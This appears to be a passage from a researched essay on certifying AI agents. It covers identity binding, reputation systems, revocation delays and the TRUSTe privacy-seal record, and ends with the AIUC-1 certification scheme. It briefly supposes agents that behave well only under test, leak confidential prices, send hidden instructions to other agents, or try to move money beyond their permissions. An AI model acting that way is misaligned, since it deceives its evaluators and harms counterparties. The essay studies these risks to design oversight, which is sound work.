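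AIMS is a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It combines credentials like SPIRE's with tokens that an agent must sign separately for each request, and it ties the agent's credentials to the agent's owner. AIMS is an individual draft, which its authors submitted on their own behalf, and not an agreed IETF standard. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security section still contained only a to-do note.

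Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco. Two established working groups discussed it, as did an exploratory session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. Flanagan thinks many of the problems are old ones that agents will cause to happen faster and on a larger scale.

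Current practice is a more basic obstacle. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If a dozen agents use the same key, a counterparty can't tell which of them a certificate describes.

### Certificates and reputations

The merchant could ask how the buyer's agent behaved in earlier deals instead of asking for a certificate. A reputation system would collect reports from the agent's past counterparties. Chan and colleagues do not include such a system among their nine types of agent infrastructure, although they ask whether agent IDs would need a "reviewing system" to be more useful.

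Reputation has the advantage of reflecting real conduct. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test may pass certification, but its customers can still report that it cheated them. However, they can report only what they notice. A merchant whose prices leak may never learn which agent leaked them, so an agent could break its promises of confidentiality and keep an excellent rating. A good record is also less informative if the owner has since replaced the agent's model.

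Merchants have reason to be wary of a new agent, because it has no record and could be a known cheat under a new name. A certificate can help, since a certifier can test the agent before its first deal.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001 in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players from a large population meet at random, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names whenever they like. Cooperation can survive if players with good reputations treat newcomers poorly until the newcomers earn good reputations themselves, which discourages players from starting again under new names. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. Charging for new names would let people trust newcomers, but it would keep out anyone who would gain less than the fee by joining.

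Xu and colleagues estimate that registering an identifier for an agent costs $0.88. An owner whose agent cheated a merchant out of a $200 lens could abandon the agent's name and buy another with a tiny part of the proceeds. Registering a hundred fake reviewers to praise the renamed agent would cost $88. Chan and colleagues mention a related fraud in which one person generated music, streamed it through numerous fake accounts and took millions of dollars from Spotify.

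Identity binding would make both tricks harder, because a company cannot replace its legal identity as easily as a blockchain identifier. It would also let a reputation attach to the owner and persist when the agent changes. The merchant could then use the owner's record to judge delivery and payment, where customers notice failures. It could rely on certificates for new agents and for hidden properties, such as how an agent stores prices.

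### Expiry and invalidation

The certifier can limit the life of a certificate in advance. Hsu and colleagues' standard form for claims about one deployment, the Agent Reliability Profile, includes a validity period and a list of changes that end it early. A Profile would ordinarily become void if the agent moved into a new domain, gained a more consequential type of action, lost a critical control or got a new owner. A change to the model or surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour would also void it. Some smaller changes would require only partial retesting.

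Their example is an agent that works on problem payments at a bank. It may read and analyse information, draft text and write internal records, but it may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank. The bank has tested these claims itself. The agent's credential refers to the Profile, so a payments platform can see which deployment is calling and what it may do. When the agent tries to move money, the bank's software blocks the attempt and logs it. Later the vendor releases a new version of the model, which is one of the listed invalidating changes. The bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day.

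This works in the example because the bank tracks its own software and notices the new version. The buyer in the lens negotiation has less reason to report a change that would make it lose a certificate, and might not know if a provider had updated the model. The example also leaves out how the payments platform learns of the suspension. The platform needs to know at least as quickly as the committee, because it deals with the agent.

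Hsu and colleagues also suggest that a Profile should lapse after a set number of days unless someone reasserts or revalidates it with fresh information. This would catch unreported changes, provided that renewal involved re-examining the agent and not just a click from its owner.

### Incident reports and revocation

Some reasons for revoking a certificate become known only when an agent harms someone. A deployer can monitor its own agent but may not see how the agent's messages affect another company's system. When someone runs an agent on their own computer, there may be no intermediary monitoring it. Chan and colleagues therefore consider reports from counterparties an important source of information.

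If the merchant finds hidden instructions in messages from the buyer's agent, the merchant's agent could send the certifier a report with the agent ID, the certificate and the signed messages. The certifier would check whether the evidence contradicts a certified claim, suspend the certificate if the danger was serious, and then investigate whether to restore or revoke it. The ID would help the certifier connect this report with reports from other merchants.

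A competitor could abuse the same process by sending false reports. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could discourage this, because reporters would no longer be anonymous. A certifier could also require signed evidence before any suspension, but that would delay action against an agent whose victims had kept poor records. It makes sense to suspend quickly when an agent can move large sums, and to investigate first when a mistaken suspension would do more harm than a short wait.

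Once the certifier revokes a certificate, counterparties still have to find out. Suppose they download a list of revoked certificates every *t* hours, and an agent carries out *r* actions an hour. If the revocation comes just after a download, the number of actions that can get through before the next one is

*N* = *r* × *t*

If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and counterparties download the revocation list every 24 hours, *N* is 24,000. The average would be 12,000 if revocations were equally likely at any time of day. Downloading the list every five minutes would cut the maximum to about 83. If counterparties checked only the expiry date, a certificate revoked at the start of a 30-day validity period could cover 720,000 further actions. These figures exclude anything the agent did before anyone reported it.

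Counterparties could instead ask the certifier whether a certificate is still valid before each important action. That nearly eliminates the delay, but it lets the certifier see who is dealing with whom. Certificates that expire after an hour require neither the list nor the query, and in this example would limit the exposure to 1,000 actions. The certifier would have to issue 24 certificates a day for each agent and could hardly repeat its tests every time, so most renewals would mean only that it had not yet heard of a problem.

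A status service can also go offline. Li and Xia describe a cloud provider that receives a properly authenticated order from a customer's agent. The customer then revokes the agent's authority, or the status service fails, and the provider has to decide whether to honour, hold, reverse or challenge the order. A merchant should set a policy for such cases in advance. For example, it might ship an order for one lens while the service is down, but hold an order for forty until it can check the certificate.

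## Judging the certifier and deciding whether to rely on the certificate

A merchant can verify a signature, match the certificate to the agent, and still be misled because the certifier did its job badly. "Infrastructure for AI Agents" argues that certificates could lead to a race to the top if certifiers do the job well. If counterparties prefer agents certified for prosocial properties, such as using mechanisms that help agents cooperate, developers have a reason to build such agents and users have a reason to choose them.

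The argument assumes that a certificate is harder to get for an agent that lacks the property. If a buyer can get a certificate of confidentiality for an agent that leaks, the cheapest way to win merchants' business is to pay for the certificate and skip the safeguards. Chan and colleagues worry that certifiers may be incompetent, do no useful checking, or be captured, meaning they serve the companies they certify. Their example is TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites and, according to research they cite, often did none of the checks it claimed.

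### What happened with web privacy seals

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without a seal among about half a million of the web's most popular sites. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

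| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's privacy seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. Complex sites might be more likely both to seek seals and to fail tests, so Edelman also compared only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms, and TRUSTe's members still did worse.

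BBBOnLine, which the Better Business Bureau ran, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local bureau. Three of the 287 sites with its seal were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for sites without the seal. That difference rests on very few sites and was not statistically significant, so it could be luck. Edelman writes that BBBOnLine's advantage also holds among complex sites, but the estimate printed for them is negative and also not significant.

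The share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy rose as its membership grew, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 2.19% of 319 a year later and 3.41% of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4% apparently because it covers the whole membership list, including less popular sites. Edelman had no tests from the 1990s and judged past members by their later conduct, so a site that was honest in 1999 but became untrustworthy afterwards counts as untrustworthy throughout.

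TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. TRUSTe said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes before they were certified. It considered SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. Edelman had named four members as untrustworthy. TRUSTe said that two of them had left the programme and that another had never been certified and was on its customer list by mistake.

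TRUSTe had a point about SiteAdvisor, which tested conduct that the seal's rules did not cover. According to Edelman's comparison, TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict what software a site offered or how much email it sent. One member, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share addresses, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 emails a week. Edelman answers that users treated the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so SiteAdvisor measured what they cared about. Both could be right, because the seal could be accurate about a site's privacy policy while users read much more into it, as they did with the browser's lock icon.

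Narrow rules don't excuse TRUSTe's handling of Gratis Internet, however. TRUSTe cleared the company after investigating complaints in 2004. The New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, breaking a promise in its privacy policy of exactly the kind the seal covered. TRUSTe replied that it had publicly expelled Gratis before the Attorney General sued. But Edelman also reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change its practices.

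In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which it accused of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process, and the FTC made the order final in March 2015. Because the case was settled, the missed reviews remain an allegation. The payment comes to less than $200 per alleged missed review, while Edelman put TRUSTe's fee at up to $7,999 a year.

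### When a certificate should change the decision

Edelman derives a simple condition for a certificate to be worth anything. Write *G* for a good agent, *B* for a bad one and *C* for a certified one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a certified agent is good is

P(*G* | *C*) = P(*C* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*C* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*C* | *B*) P(*B*)]

The certificate raises the merchant's trust if this exceeds P(*G*), the chance that an agent is good before the merchant sees any certificate. That requires

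P(*C* | *G*) > P(*C* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*C* | *B*) P(*B*)

Subtracting P(*C* | *G*) P(*G*) from both sides leaves P(*C* | *G*) P(*B*) on the left, because P(*G*) and P(*B*) add up to 1. Dividing by P(*B*) gives

P(*C* | *G*) > P(*C* | *B*)

Good agents must get the certificate more often than bad ones do. TRUSTe's seal did not meet this condition. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

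A certificate can meet the condition and still be too weak to act on. Suppose 95% of the agents that contact the merchant are good. A deal with a good agent earns $1, and a deal with a bad one costs $50. If *p* is the chance that an agent is good, the merchant should deal when

*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > 0

which means when *p* is above 50/51, or about 98.04%. With no certificate to go on, the merchant should turn everyone away. Now suppose that a certifier approves 90% of good agents. The merchant's decision depends on how many bad ones it also approves:

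| Bad agents certified | Certified agents that are good | Average result per deal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.3% | gain of $0.12 | Deal |
| 60% | 96.6% | loss of $0.73 | Refuse |

Both certifiers approve good agents more often than bad ones, but only the stricter one is useful to this merchant. Before the merchant sees a certificate, the odds that an agent is good are 19 to 1, and the merchant needs better than 50 to 1. A certificate multiplies the odds by P(*C* | *G*) / P(*C* | *B*), so this ratio has to exceed 50/19, or about 2.6. It is 3 for the stricter certifier and 1.5 for the laxer one. If a certifier approves 90% of good agents, it can approve at most 34% of bad ones for its certificate to justify the deal.

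The more a bad agent could cost the merchant, the stricter the certifier has to be. If the loss would be $500, the certifier could approve no more than 3.4% of bad agents. The merchant can also reduce the possible loss itself, by requiring payment in advance and disclosing less about its prices. If that cut the loss to $10, the merchant could deal with anyone, without asking for a certificate, and make 45 cents on average.

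These calculations require the share of bad agents that a certifier approves, which certifiers rarely know. A merchant cannot infer it from a rejection rate like TRUSTe's 12%, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still approve most of the bad ones. The share can also rise over time, because cheats have more reason to get a certificate once merchants insist on one. A merchant that set its policy when the certifier approved 30% of bad agents could be losing money by the time the certifier approves 60%.

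### Incentives and remedies

Edelman suggests that TRUSTe survived because some users learn slowly, or never, which seals to ignore. If all users learned quickly, they would ignore a useless seal, sites would stop paying for it and it would disappear. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe, partly to head off regulation, and their reputation made the seal valuable to less reputable sites that joined later. Agents' software might learn faster if merchants pooled their results, but a merchant that never updates its list of accepted certifiers would learn as slowly as any web user.

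TRUSTe was also paid by the sites it judged, and only when it certified them. Charging the same fee whatever the result would remove the immediate reward for approval, but a certifier would still want the applicant's business next year. An overseer could address that by assigning each applicant a certifier and paying certifiers from a common fund, so that applicants couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

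Edelman also proposes making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care. At the time, TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability. In the merchant's example, a certifier that had to cover every $50 loss would pay about $1.69 per deal if it approved 60% of bad agents, and $0.86 if it approved 30%. It would have good reason to test more carefully, but also to charge more and to reject honest agents that are hard to assess. Courts may not help much, since Edelman notes that attempts to hold credit rating agencies and auditors liable for similar mistakes have had mixed results.

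Publishing complaints would cost less. Edelman's model is the US Department of Transportation, which collects and summarises complaints about airlines. Users could have learned something about TRUSTe from a public record of 3,416 complaints and no required changes. But published complaints, like a reputation system, would miss leaks that merchants never discover.

Random re-testing would catch some of what complaints miss, but the samples have to be large. Suppose an overseer re-tests 50 of each certifier's approved agents and always recognises a bad one. It should expect to find about one bad agent approved by the stricter certifier in the example and two approved by the laxer one, too small a difference to tell the certifiers apart. With 500 agents each, it should expect about 9 and 17. Submitting agents with known faults to the certifiers would be more efficient. Of 50 such agents, the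 stricter certifier would approve about 15 and the laxer one about 30. This would directly measure the figure the merchant needs, provided that the planted faults resembled those of real cheats.

Somebody also has to set rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies the competence needed by bodies that certify companies against the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). But a body could be very good at auditing management without knowing how to test whether an agent leaks prices.

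Stricter certification is slow and expensive, and may attract few applicants. BBBOnLine's privacy programme had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman checked, and it later closed to new applicants. BBBOnLine also offered a reliability seal, which had about fifty thousand members. It examined these members less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than members of the privacy programme. Unlike BBBOnLine's local evaluators, an agent certifier could automate many of its tests, but telling good agents from bad ones would still depend partly on judgement about what to test and how to interpret the results.

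### AIUC-1

At least one certification scheme for agents is already operating. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to insure damage done by AI agents (Goldman, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and risks to society.

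AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, explains how the scheme works. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls around an identified agent. AIUC runs technical tests of the agent, repeats them periodically, and issues the certificate after reviewing the evidence. For an agent that might make an unauthorised refund, an auditor would look for settings that restrict it to approved tools and limit its transactions. A tester would then try to get it to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its remit. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control.

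Audit firms describe the audits somewhat differently. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an audit of the applicant's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. Both firms sell this work, so their descriptions are partly advertising.

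Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises several concerns about independence. The vendor decides which agent and which tools to submit, and chooses its own auditor. AIUC accredits those auditors, writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's own team also helps the applicant find and fix gaps during the assessment, which usually takes four to eight weeks. This may well produce a better agent, but AIUC then has to judge fixes that it helped to plan.

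AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. This is a better incentive than TRUSTe had, and it resembles the liability that Edelman proposed. However, it only works for losses that somebody notices, the policy covers and the insured claims for. A merchant whose prices leaked from a buyer's certified agent might have no claim on the buyer's policy, and AIUC would then lose nothing.

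AIUC publishes the standard's requirements and controls in a public registry. It repeats its technical tests of an agent every quarter, but Zeltser says the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser advises companies to ask the vendor for evidence from the latest retest and to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

This advice suits a company that has weeks to read a report before choosing a vendor, but the merchant selling lenses has only seconds to decide and no relationship with the vendor. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use of its product is properly configured, and it wants machine-readable assurance records to remain optional. An AIUC-1 certificate could be useful evidence for the kind of certificate Chan and colleagues propose, but somebody would still have to connect it to the agent instance asking for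 forty lenses.

In October 2026 AIUC joined with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, to offer a certification covering business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The AICPA has more experience of supervising auditors than AIUC, and it already governs SOC 2, a widely used form of report on a company's controls. If the AICPA also took over accrediting auditors, that would answer part of Zeltser's criticism.

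### Demand, compatibility and the role of governments

BSI reports that 63% of senior leaders say they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. But saying so committed them to nothing, and BSI sells validation. Merchants refusing uncertified agents and giving up the sales would be much stronger evidence of demand.

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects companies to build most of the systems that help agents deal with one another, because these make their products more useful. Companies have less reason to manage risks to everyone else, since users rarely choose an agent on that basis. The race to the top may be uneven, then, because merchants have reason to reward an agent for keeping their prices secret but much less reason to reward it for not spreading malicious instructions to strangers' agents.

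Even willing merchants need certificates that their software recognises. Chan and colleagues note that a dominant company might gain from refusing to recognise a competitor's certificates, much as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. A small certifier with better tests could lose to a worse one that already has large companies as partners. Common formats would help, and Hsu and colleagues want any institution, vendor or assurance firm that meets their requirements to be able to produce Profiles. But if every certifier used the same tests, one blind spot could affect all of them. AIUC warns that in its own industry, relying on a few providers or testing methods can produce false confidence in many places at once.

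A widely adopted certificate would also be hard to replace. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet providers use to tell each other how to route traffic. It accepts routing claims without verifying them. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, yet providers have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version. A weak agent certificate could last for the same reason. An agent that switched to a better one would lose business until most merchants accepted it, and merchants would gain little from accepting it until most agents had switched.

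The only clear need Chan sees for governments to act is to let agents' counterparties verify government-issued IDs, for example by publishing a cryptographic key. Otherwise, Chan would have governments monitor private systems for security, fair treatment of all agents and interoperability, and consider convening or regulating companies if problems appear. The history of privacy seals suggests that governments should monitor the certifiers as well. In 1999, the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to regulation, and fifteen years later it announced its case against TRUSTe.

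Regulators may not be ready to do this for agents. The guidance on managing model risk that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. Hsu and colleagues say supervisors also lack a common vocabulary for comparing one bank's agents with another's. They fear that if an agent causes serious harm before such a vocabulary exists, regulators will respond with blunt rules that also restrict useful agents.
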